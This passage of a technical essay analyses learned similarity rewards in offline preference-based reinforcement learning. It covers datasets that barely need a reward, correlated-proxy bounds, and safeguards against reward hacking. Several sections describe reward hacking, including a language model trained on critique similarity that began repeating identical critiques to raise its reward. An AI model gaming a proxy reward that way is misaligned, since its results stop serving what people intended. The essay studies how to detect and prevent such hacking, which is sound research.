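| CQL | Yes, and lowers them | No |
| Imitation, then choosing by value | Yes, when the robot runs | No |
| Model-based training | Usually | Yes, for predicted trajectories |
| Online training | Depends on the algorithm | Yes, for real trajectories |

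### States that only the policy visits

Even a cautiously trained policy eventually has to act in states that its own actions lead to. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of leaving the states that the dataset covers, a robot stays within them for a whole 1,000-step episode only 37% of the time. A slightly wrong torque is enough to put the robot in a posture that no recording contains, and its next action then depends on how the policy network generalises.

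Park and colleagues tested how much this matters by training IQL on six datasets and then continuing the training online. They compared the policy's actions with an expert's in the training data, in held-out recordings, and in the states the policy itself visited. In many tasks, online training reduced errors in the visited states but left errors in the other two sets roughly unchanged. Errors in the visited states also predicted performance best. They infer that current methods already do about as well as they can on familiar states. They note that their measure can mislead when several actions are equally good, as when a robot passes an obstacle on the right and the expert passes it on the left.

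*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) uses a similar measure to compare two newer methods, training them on mediocre HalfCheetah recordings and testing them on states from expert recordings. The errors were 0.458 and 0.462 with one dataset, and 0.560 and 0.582 with the other. The paper treats the lower error in each pair as evidence of better generalisation, but the differences are small.

A mistake in an unfamiliar state is different from exploitation of the reward. SARA's policy is fixed by the time it runs and doesn't search for high similarity, so a robot that falls over in a new posture may simply not know what to do there. One of Park and colleagues' remedies would bring the search back. While the robot runs, it shifts each action in the direction that raises the learned value,

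$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. This improved on ordinary IQL in many of eight tasks. With SARA's rewards, the robot would be increasing its predicted similarity in exactly those states where neither labels nor recordings have tested the prediction.

Their other remedy is to collect data with wider coverage, even if its quality is lower. Policies trained on recordings of experts generally improved when the experts' actions contained more random noise. However, they knew the reward for every recorded step, whereas SARA has to infer it from a few hundred labels. Doubling the variety of the recordings while still labelling only 100 pairs narrows the deployment gap but widens the labelling gap.

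## Why good benchmark returns say little about the reward

A natural reply to these worries is that policies trained on similarity rewards perform well, and that they should perform worse if the similarity score seriously misjudged behaviour. With the original human labels, SARA's policies averaged 77.8 over its six main datasets, compared with 76.2 when Rajaram and colleagues gave IQL the environment reward instead.

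Preference Transformer's policies averaged 76.8, so two quite different rewards, each learned from at most 500 comparisons, surprisingly did as well as the reward that the benchmark uses to grade the policies. Both learned rewards may be excellent, or the reward may hardly matter on these datasets. In 2023, two research groups tested the second possibility by training policies on worthless rewards.

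### Datasets that hardly need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, took 17 D4RL datasets and overwrote the reward at every step, once with zero and once with the dataset's average reward. Their main results come from advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm behind IQL's policy extraction step, with three random seeds. They measured how much each dataset depends on its reward by

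$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(G - \max(A, Z, U),\, 0\big)}{G - \min(A, Z, U)},$$

where $G$ is the return of a policy trained on the true reward, $A$ and $Z$ are the returns with the average and zero rewards, and $U$ is the return of a policy that acts at random. They set the bar for testing learned rewards at 20%.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
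|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, medium size | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20% |
| Hopper, replay data | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 18.3 | 1% |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 17% |

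Twelve of the 17 datasets failed the check, including four of SARA's six main datasets (the last four in the table). The returns printed for kitchen-mixed would give 0% instead of 17%, but the dataset fails either way. SARA's other two main datasets are for the walker, which Shin and colleagues did not test.

They recommend the five datasets that passed: two mazes, the traffic task, HalfCheetah with random data, and a third kitchen dataset called kitchen-complete. They found that the reward generally matters when the recordings are highly varied or serve many different goals.

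The algebra partly explains this. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every recorded action gets the weight $e^0 = 1$. Advantage-weighted regression then becomes plain imitation, so good recordings produce a good policy without any reward. A constant reward can do more if some episodes end early. As described earlier, a positive constant rewards the hopper for staying upright. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a state followed by 50 more steps has a value of 39.5, and a state followed by 500 more has a value of 99.3.

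Whether a dataset passes also depends on the algorithm. With conservative Q-learning, the hopper replay data lost 21% (by a slightly different formula), while kitchen-complete lost less than 15% with each of the three other algorithms that Shin and colleagues tried. They did not try IQL, so their table gives reason for caution about SARA's datasets but doesn't show how much SARA's reward contributed.

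A dataset that fails the check also makes it hard to tell methods apart. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which segments people judge. On HalfCheetah's replay data, which failed, all five reached 94% to 100% of the performance achieved with the true reward. On the medium-sized maze, they ranged from 44% to 86%.

### The survival instinct

Even a reward that is the opposite of the true one can produce a good policy. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, giving many of them rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On the hopper's "medium" data, the ATAC algorithm scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zero, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with negated ones.

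Their explanation starts from pessimism. Many offline algorithms assign a low value to actions whose consequences the data don't show. Suppose one recording stops after 50 steps because the hopper fell, and another continues for 1,000 steps. Even if every step earns zero, a pessimistic algorithm prefers the second recording, because it expects the worst from whatever comes after the end of the first. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

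$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{while } \pi \text{ stays within the recorded states and actions},$$

where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset carries and $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that the policy $\pi$ collects. They call the tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct.

Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, meaning that policies that can stay there for long are also good by the true reward. Expert recordings have this bias because they contain little besides good behaviour to imitate. Datasets in which longer recordings are better also have it, as most of the hopper and walker datasets do. Replay datasets have less of it because they offer many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor.

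HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length provides no information. On the medium-expert data, IQL scored 94.8 with the true reward, 70.8 with random rewards, 56.5 with zero rewards and 37.9 with negated rewards.

IQL's results on SARA's four locomotion datasets are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues changed the data as well as the reward. They deleted the final transition of every fall so that falling would lead outside the data. The table therefore includes a control with the true reward and the same deletions.

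| Dataset | Plain imitation | Zero | Random | Negated | True, falls deleted | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 61.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 | 77.9 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 19.3 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 57.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 103.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 28.0 | 111.0 |

Once the falls are removed from the replay data, the true reward does no better than the wrong rewards that appear to ruin the policy. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of how IQL responds to a wrong reward when the falls remain. On the hopper's medium-expert data, the negated reward beat the true one under equal conditions. However, the researchers chose IQL's settings separately for each reward based on true performance, which may have helped the negated reward.

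Plain imitation is a rough baseline for SARA because it uses neither rewards nor terminal signals. On the walker's medium-expert data, SARA scored 108, only five points above imitation. On the replay data, it scored 85 for the hopper and 78 for the walker, far above imitation, so its reward must have contributed something. It could have done so simply by rewarding the robot for staying upright. Running IQL with a constant reward and the terminal signals for falls kept would show how well that incentive works alone, but Rajaram and colleagues report no such run.

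Returns from different papers can be compared only roughly. IQL trained on the true reward scored 109 on the hopper medium-expert data in Li and colleagues' tests and 81 in SARA's. On the hopper replay data, it scored 61 in Li and colleagues' tests and 92 in SARA's. Differences in implementation and evaluation can evidently change a return by about 30 points even when the algorithm, dataset and reward are the same.

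A good return can still be enough for someone who only wants a hopper that stays up and moves forward, whatever produced the policy. But Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily correct a bias in the recordings. If people came to prefer a slow, careful gait, a policy that succeeded because of the recordings might hardly change.

### Returns and correlations in SARA's results

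Rajaram and colleagues also computed the Pearson correlation between the learned reward and the environment reward across all transitions in each full dataset. This correlation is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relation, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect decreasing one. SARA's average correlation was higher than Preference Transformer's on all six datasets at all four rates of label error, but its return was higher in only 16 of these 24 comparisons.

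A larger lead in correlation did not bring a larger lead in return either. Across the 24 comparisons, the two leads have a correlation of about −0.2. The comparisons aren't independent, so this number shouldn't carry much weight, but it gives no sign that returns track the quality of the reward. Four of the comparisons show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Preference Transformer: correlation | Preference Transformer: return | SARA: correlation | SARA: return | Environment reward: return |
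|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert, 0% | −0.09 ± 0.09 | 89.6 ± 28.3 | 0.55 ± 0.14 | 80.5 ± 48.1 | 80.8 ± 44.5 |
| Hopper, replay, 0% | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 74.5 ± 21.3 | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 84.7 ± 3.1 | 92.3 ± 13.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert, 40% | −0.14 ± 0.03 | 93.7 ± 16.9 | 0.51 ± 0.37 | 109.0 ± 4.2 | 107.6 ± 8.5 |
| Kitchen, mixed, 10% | −0.26 ± 0.08 | 53.4 ± 9.7 | −0.14 ± 0.33 | 50.3 ± 7.9 | 54.0 ± 16.4 |

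On the hopper's medium-expert data, Preference Transformer's reward has a slightly negative correlation with the environment reward, yet its policies averaged nine points more than SARA's. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that a good Bradley-Terry reward can be better for learning than the environment reward when the data contain many expert recordings. The survival instinct is another possible explanation, which would give the learned reward less credit. IQL still scored 94.5 on this dataset with a negated reward, whose correlation with the environment reward is exactly −1.

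The nine-point difference may also be chance. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. For returns, these combine the variation between eight training runs with that between episodes within a run. They imply a standard error of up to 20 points for the difference between the two averages.

SARA's own results on this dataset show just as clearly that return can hold up when the reward gets worse. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 10%, 20% and 40%, the reward's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.28, 0.14 and 0.13, while the return went from 80 to 85, 85 and 83. At 20%, the standard deviation of the correlation was 0.55, so some of the eight encoders must have produced rewards with a negative correlation, yet the average return was no lower than at 0%.

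The way Rajaram and colleagues report returns could also hide a reward's faults. They tested each policy repeatedly during training, averaged the returns over recent tests and over the eight runs, and reported the highest average. Averaging keeps one lucky run from determining the score, and they treated every method the same way. But if a policy improves and then deteriorates by exploiting errors in the reward, the highest average comes from before the decline. Someone training a policy without the environment reward would not know to stop at that point.

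### What correlation over recorded steps can show

Correlation is better evidence about the reward than benchmark returns are. It covers every recorded step, including the large majority that no person judged, so it tests whether the encoder generalises from the labelled segments to the rest of the dataset. SARA's correlation of 0.84 on the walker's medium-expert data, with the original labels, is a success.

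However, a reward with a low correlation is not necessarily bad. Suppose a slow gait alternates between speeds of 0 and 2, and a fast one between 1 and 3. A reward that gives 0 to every step of the slow gait and 1 to every step of the fast one ranks the gaits perfectly, but its correlation with speed is only 0.45. Something like this may explain how Preference Transformer reached 74.5 on the hopper replay data with a correlation of 0.04. Or its reward may have been positive on average, which would have encouraged the hopper to stay upright. Adding a constant to a reward does not change its correlation, so the correlation would not show this.

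The environment reward is also a stand-in for what people wanted. For the hopper, it is 1 for being upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty on torque. The hopper is upright in nearly every recorded step, so the correlation mostly measures agreement about speed. The labellers also marked down abnormal movement, which this formula doesn't include.

High correlations can hide two of the faults discussed earlier. A reward based only on leaning forward would correlate well with speed as long as the fast walkers in the recordings lean. Rare errors also barely lower the correlation. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right on 99% of steps, but on the other 1%, all stumbles, it is two standard deviations above average when it should be two below. The correlation is still 0.92. Errors this rare can still have a large effect on the policy. In the earlier example of advantage weighting,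 the 1% of transitions with inflated values received 17% of the policy's weight.

For unrecorded behaviour, which matters once training goes beyond the dataset, the correlation provides no evidence at all.

### Why the kitchen results do not isolate blurring

Kitchen-mixed seems a likely place for a blurred prototype, because one vector has to represent good performance on several subtasks, such as moving a kettle and opening a cabinet. SARA's correlation there is close to zero, at 0.06 with the original labels and −0.14, 0.03 and 0.02 as the errors increase.

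But Preference Transformer, which has no prototype to blur, scored only 0.01 with the original labels and about −0.25 at every higher error rate. Its denoising variant did worse, falling to −0.49. The low scores could come from something the methods share, such as having only 100 labelled pairs for states and actions with 69 dimensions in total.

SARA's standard deviations on this dataset are between 0.33 and 0.35, so some encoders ranked the recorded steps moderately well and others ranked them backwards. SARA's average correlation was 0.39 on kitchen-partial, which also combines subtasks, so combining subtasks doesn't by itself reduce the correlation to zero. Separating the recordings by subtask and computing each group's cosine to the prototype would be more informative than any of these averages.

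### A test that could find the faults

Some researchers already screen their datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the true reward with zero, random and negated rewards, on the grounds that a dataset is unsuitable if wrong rewards also work. Others still judge learned rewards by D4RL returns, as *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

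Low returns can reveal a poor reward on suitable tasks. Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward for a simulated walker that had to run or flip. The predicted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies did much worse than policies based on the true reward.

Shin and colleagues built tasks on which the recordings alone cannot produce the right behaviour. In one, they recorded 1,000 episodes, each 200 steps long, of a cart with a pole attached moving at random, then trained policies for different preferences. The pole spun clockwise for 71 steps per episode in the data and for 128 under the policy trained to spin it clockwise. For counterclockwise spinning, the figures were 72 and 190. Both policies were trained on the same recordings, so only the learned rewards can explain why they spin the pole in opposite directions.

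A decisive test of SARA could extend this design to a small robot that crosses a floor with an obstacle in the middle. All episodes would have the same length, and the researchers would first confirm that IQL fails with zero, constant, random and negated rewards. They would then introduce one difficulty at a time:

| Difficulty | Measurement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good routes, in proportions from 50:50 to 90:10 | Cosine to the prototype for each route, for switching between them and for collisions | Switching or colliding scores higher than a clean pass |
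| A lamp, lit in 95% of preferred segments and 5% of the others | Change in cosine when only the lamp's input changes | A bad pass with the lamp lit scores higher than a good one with it off |
| A corner of the floor, missing first from the labelled segments and then from all recordings | Agreement between cosine and true quality in separate recordings of that corner | The ranking is right elsewhere and wrong in the corner |

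Researchers can switch the lamp on or off in a recording without changing the robot's motion. This avoids a difficulty with the leaning walker, whose posture affects its balance. Removing the corner in two stages separates the labelling gap from the deployment gap.

Showing that a failure comes from using a single vector would also require a comparison with two rewards that lack this restriction and are trained on the same labels. One would have a prototype for each route, and the other would be a nonlinear Bradley-Terry network. A linear Bradley-Terry reward would not work for this comparison because it also favours blends.

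Eight training runs would probably be too few. If correlations vary between encoders as much as they did on kitchen-mixed, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two conditions takes about 50 encoders per condition, by the usual rule of thumb. Rajaram and colleagues typically trained an encoder in less than half an hour on one graphics processor, so training all 100 would take about 50 hours. Training policies takes longer, but most of the measurements in the table need only the encoder.

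## When high similarity stops meaning good behaviour

A policy can earn a high similarity reward and still behave badly without hacking the reward. The reward may have scored the recordings incorrectly from the start, or the policy may be poor at its task for reasons unrelated to the reward. Distinguishing these cases from reward hacking requires a definition of hacking that includes a point of comparison.

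### A definition with a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare every trained policy with a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing a reward. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed, which is correlated with short commutes when humans drive. A policy trained on average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so the motorway traffic speeds up while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

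The definition has two parts. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy that training uses, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ collects, with later steps discounted.

- $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with $R$ is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$.

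The first part excludes rewards such as $-R$, which lead to terrible behaviour but nobody would have considered a reasonable stand-in for $R$. The second part sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy that still beats the base policy does not count as hacking.

For SARA, the natural base policy is the mixture of controllers that produced the recordings. With this choice, the correlations that Rajaram and colleagues computed over whole datasets estimate $r$, apart from the discounting. The correlations are clearly positive for the hopper and the walker with the original labels, but about zero on kitchen-mixed. A bad policy on kitchen-mixed would therefore show that the reward was already wrong on the data.

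SARA's average returns on the four hopper and walker datasets all exceed the imitation scores that Li and colleagues measured. By this definition, none of those averages shows reward hacking, at least if the environment reward is the true one. But the averages come from the best point in training, which could hide a later decline.

### Failures that resemble hacking

Yang and colleagues, who developed FB-PbRL, use the term reward over-optimisation for their walker experiment in which clustered Bradley-Terry predictions led to low returns. But they do not show the true return rising and then falling as optimisation continues. Their plot compares predicted and true rewards directly, and the two already disagree, so the experiment mainly shows that the reward was inaccurate before any policy exploited it.

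Fine-tuning the networks with a separate Bradley-Terry reward model gave lower average returns than the paper's usual method, which fits a latent vector to the preferences. The returns were 537 against 622 for the cheetah, 601 against 795 for the walker, and 714 against 847 for a four-legged robot. The comparison doesn't show whether the policies exploited the reward model.

Another of the paper's results is ordinary poor performance in a maze task, where a point has to reach one of four corners and the recordings are concentrated near the top left. FB-PbRL's average return was 927 out of a possible 1,000 for the top-left goal and 6 for the bottom-right one. In a separate comparison, five methods that received true rewards scored between 0.2 and 236 at the bottom right. A perfect reward would not have solved this, because the recordings contain too little about that corner.

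*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a similar question for models trained on images and text, namely whether reinforcement learning creates the hacking or leaves an existing weakness uncorrected. One of its checks covers only the answers whose proxy reward rose during training. Hacked answers made up an even larger share of these than of all answers, which suggests that training reinforced them. The same check would work for SARA, with recorded behaviour as the baseline and people judging the segments whose similarity had increased most.

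### How far a correlated proxy can be trusted

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how a policy's true reward compares with that of the base policy. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Let $\tilde G$ be its gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy ($\sigma_{\tilde R}$). Then

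$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The square root is a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy.

The theorem measures the difference in behaviour with the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$. To compute it, we divide how often the new policy visits each state-action pair by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. The result is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and 9 if the new policy visits only pairs that make up a tenth of the base policy's visits, each ten times as often as the base policy does. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy visits any pair that the base policy never visits.

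The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ reduces the penalty for a good proxy and removes it for a perfect one. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the best guarantee achievable at a given divergence gets worse as $r$ falls, even though the $1/r$ in front seems to favour weak proxies.

A reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still favour bad behaviour. In the earlier example of stumbles, the correlation is 0.92, but the reward rates stumbles, which make up 1% of recorded steps, two standard deviations above average instead of two below.

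| Share of steps the policy spends stumbling | $\chi^2$ | Change in proxy | Change in true reward | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as recorded) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17% | 2.6 | +0.32 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 99 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −2.1 |

The second and third rows show reward hacking in the strict sense, even though most people would call the proxy excellent. The guarantee is nearly tight here, so no better general bound could have ruled out this outcome.

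The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the gain in the proxy exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the proof shows that the gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With SARA's correlation of 0.84 on the walker's medium-expert data, a policy therefore needs at least 54% of the largest gain possible at its distance from the recordings. With the correlation of 0.39 on the hopper replay data, it needs 92%, so the guarantee covers only policies whose changes in behaviour raise the proxy by nearly as much as possible.

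Failing this test doesn't prove that a policy is worse. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy is better under both rewards, but the guarantee still can't rise above zero.

### What the comparisons have to cover

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, distinguishes fitting a reward to preferences from optimising it, and examines what a good fit guarantees once optimisation begins. A low average error alone guarantees little. If a reward is off by 4 on one recorded step in a million and exact elsewhere, its mean squared error is only 0.000016, but a policy that can repeat that step forever collects the error of 4 each time. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, can be as large as if the reward had been wrong everywhere.

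A useful guarantee must therefore bound the largest error that a policy can reach. Yang and colleagues give one for the version of FB-PbRL that keeps its networks fixed and only searches for a latent vector. If the estimated reward is off by at most $e$ everywhere, the policy loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted return, plus an error $\epsilon_{FB}$ from the pre-trained networks. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the first term is $200e$.

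What remains is to limit $e$. For each preference pair, add up the backward vectors $B$ over the winner's steps and subtract the same sum for the loser. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ measure how much these differences vary along the direction in which they vary least. With high probability, the steps of the proof lead to

$$e \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d \log(1/\delta)/n + \lambda}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda}},$$

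where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ the length of the latent vector, $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure, $\lambda > 0$ a regularisation constant and $C$ a constant. (The published statement omits the square root over the denominator. Read literally, it would promise perfect policies for a large enough $\lambda$.)

The walker that leans forward illustrates $\lambda_{\min}$. Good walking and leaning are each coded as +1, and bad walking and upright posture as −1. If winners are always good and leaning, and losers always bad and upright, every difference is $(2, 2)$. The differences don't vary along the direction that separates walking from leaning, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0 and the guarantee is useless however many pairs people label. If a tenth of the pairs instead compare a good upright walker with a bad leaning one, $\lambda_{\min}$ rises to 0.8. If only one pair in a hundred does,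 $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.08, and the same guarantee takes about ten times as many labels.

SARA meets few of the conditions behind either guarantee:

| Condition | Needed by | SARA's similarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Positive correlation with the true reward on recorded behaviour | Laidlaw and colleagues | Met for the hopper and walker, judged by the environment reward; doubtful for kitchen-mixed |
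| A reward that depends only on the state and action | Both | Not met, since the encoder also uses the history |
| A policy that visits nothing outside the base policy's behaviour | Laidlaw and colleagues | Encouraged by IQL, but not ensured |
| A reward linear in fixed features | Yang and colleagues | Not met, since the cosine divides by the latent's length |
| A Bradley-Terry fit to the pairs | Yang and colleagues | Not met, since SARA discards the pairing |

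Counting the whole history as part of the state would meet the second condition. But two policies rarely produce the same long history, so $\chi^2$ would become enormous and the first guarantee would be almost useless.

### The upper limit of 1

Cosine similarity has an apparent protection that a linear reward lacks, because no behaviour, however strange, can score above 1. As the leaning walker showed, this cap limits how much a policy gains by exaggerating a cue.

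Because cosine similarity is bounded, the error at each step is limited, but the error can repeat at every step. Suppose good walking scores 0.90 per step and holding a particular crouch scores 0.95. Over 1,000 steps, the crouch earns 950 and the walk 900, even though the crouch's score is never more than 1 too high at any step. In the worst case, the cosine is wrong by 2 at every step, which adds up to 200 with a discount factor of 0.99.

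*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for language-model agents. It compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of a reference run. Retries and repeated observations match the reference well without making progress, so a step earns credit only if it matches a point beyond every point already credited. An agent can therefore earn credit for each part of the reference only once. A robot that should walk indefinitely has no final point to reach, so the rule would need a different definition of progress.

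Rescaling can also undo the effect of the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trains a language model on the cosine $s$ between its output and a reference text. Scores up to a threshold $\tau$ earn nothing, and higher ones earn

$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

The rule focuses training on improving behaviour that is already minimally adequate, but with a threshold of 0.8, it turns cosines of 0.90 and 0.95 into rewards of 0.50 and 0.75. An error of 0.05 in the cosine therefore becomes an error of 0.25 in the reward.

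GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so scores of 0.899, 0.900 and 0.901 have exactly the same effect as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking in image generators, because it magnifies tiny differences that have nothing to do with quality. IQL doesn't normalise within groups, but it multiplies advantages by a constant before taking exponentials, so small differences between cosines can have a large effect there too.

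Because similarity cannot exceed 1, Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee covers fewer policies. Suppose the recorded steps have an average similarity of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. No policy can then gain more than two standard deviations in the proxy, while the penalty for leaving the base policy keeps growing. At a correlation of 0.84, the guarantee turns negative for any policy that concentrates evenly on less than 7% of the recorded behaviour. At a correlation of 0.39, that threshold rises to about 17%.

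### Experiments that optimise similarity

None of the experiments that follow uses SARA or a prototype learned from preferences. They show what happens when training pursues other similarity scores.

In the most relevant study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow written instructions in games. They rewarded each agent for the cosine similarity between its behaviour and an instruction, using vision-language encoders that they had fine-tuned on expert play. The games were a survival game, Montezuma's Revenge and a grid world with long sequences of tasks. These agents often did worse than agents rewarded only for finding something new.

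Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and broke the match by negating the instruction, reversing the recording, swapping the order of two subtasks or cutting one out. The altered pairs still scored high on similarity, even though the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents settled on the easiest moves that earned a similarity reward, such as heading in a certain direction, and neglected actions that needed precise timing.

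Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding wrong behaviour does more harm than failing to reward right behaviour. A false reward makes a state seem closer to the goal than it is, and the agent later has to redo the task. They recommend an all-or-nothing reward, plus a term that reduces reliance on noisy signals, and report that this helped considerably.

This is partly reward hacking and partly a reward that was already wrong, since the encoder scored the spoiled pairs wrongly before any agent trained on the reward. SARA might have the same weakness with incomplete or reordered behaviour unless its labelled segments include such failures.

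*EgoForge* (2026), a system that generates first-person video of someone carrying out a task, was tested on a shortcut: a clip that only repeated the image of the finished task. The clip scored 0.82 for visual match with the goal, but 0.21 and 0.30 on two other parts of the reward, which measure cause and effect over time and consistency of the environment. Its total was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated clips. A similar test for SARA could use a still pose from the middle of a good stride, since SARA has no second reward term to detect it.

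Evidence from text is mixed. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) compares ways of training a language model to explain its answers. Three other language models judged the explanations, and training on semantic similarity to reference explanations ranked first. It was rated 1554, against 1507 for rewarding shared words and 1467 for the baseline. Its 87-point lead over the baseline corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. Its answers were about as accurate as those from rewarding shared words (58.1% against 58.0%). Optimising similarity can therefore produce explanations that judges prefer, at least over a training run of ordinary length.

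*REVEAL* (2025), which explains why an image looks AI-generated, dropped embedding similarity after preliminary tests because explanations with nearly the same meaning sometimes failed to get the highest score. It uses a language model to judge similarity instead. This replaces an inaccurate reward, but the new judge may be open to exploitation too.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes such exploitation, though it doesn't measure similarity with a cosine. A model in training earned a reward when its critiques covered the points in human critiques, and it began writing far too many critiques. A replacement score also counted superfluous points against the model. After longer training with that score, the model repeated identical critiques, and its reward for similarity rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

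Image generators show the same pattern with learned quality scores. In one run in *Pref-GRPO*, the reward kept rising while the images began to collapse around step 160, with heavily oversaturated colours. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) treats this as a general problem of late training. Training length therefore matters when comparing these results, and a similarity reward that looks safe after a short run may not stay safe in a longer one.

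### Staying near known behaviour

The bound suggests a safeguard: maximise the proxy minus a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin doses for diabetics, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. They compared it with the usual penalty, which measures only how the policy's actions differ from the base policy's in the states the policy reaches. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

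| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the base policy. The penalty on visited states and actions prevented this in every case. It closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward for insulin, and 11% for the pandemic.

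The insulin simulation shows why similar actions are not enough. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so at each step the policy gives slightly less than the base policy would. The shortfalls accumulate until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty on differences in actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

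That result matters for offline learning because weighted imitation and the penalties discussed earlier mostly restrict actions, and small errors in a walker's torques can add up in the same way.

Directly restricting which states a policy visits is harder. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to tell the new policy's visits from the base policy's. This requires running the new policy, and they leave offline learning to future work. They also chose the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Their theory recommends a strength of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but someone who has only preference labels doesn't know $r$.

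### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Another safeguard lowers the reward itself where it is unreliable, by replacing $\hat r$ with $\hat r - \lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ estimates the uncertainty. An ensemble of separately trained reward models provides one such estimate.

Suppose three SARA encoders score a familiar stride at 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68, and an unfamiliar lunge at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The lunge has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70. Subtracting one standard deviation puts the stride ahead, at 0.68 against 0.45. This correction works only if the encoders disagree about the unfamiliar movement. If all three learned from the same leaning walkers, they may all overrate the lean, and their agreement will be mistaken for high confidence.

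Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise novelty in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a smaller network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The predictions tend to fail on unusual answers, and the squared error serves as $\alpha$. The title refers to the reverse idea in exploration, curiosity, where an agent earns a bonus for such errors.

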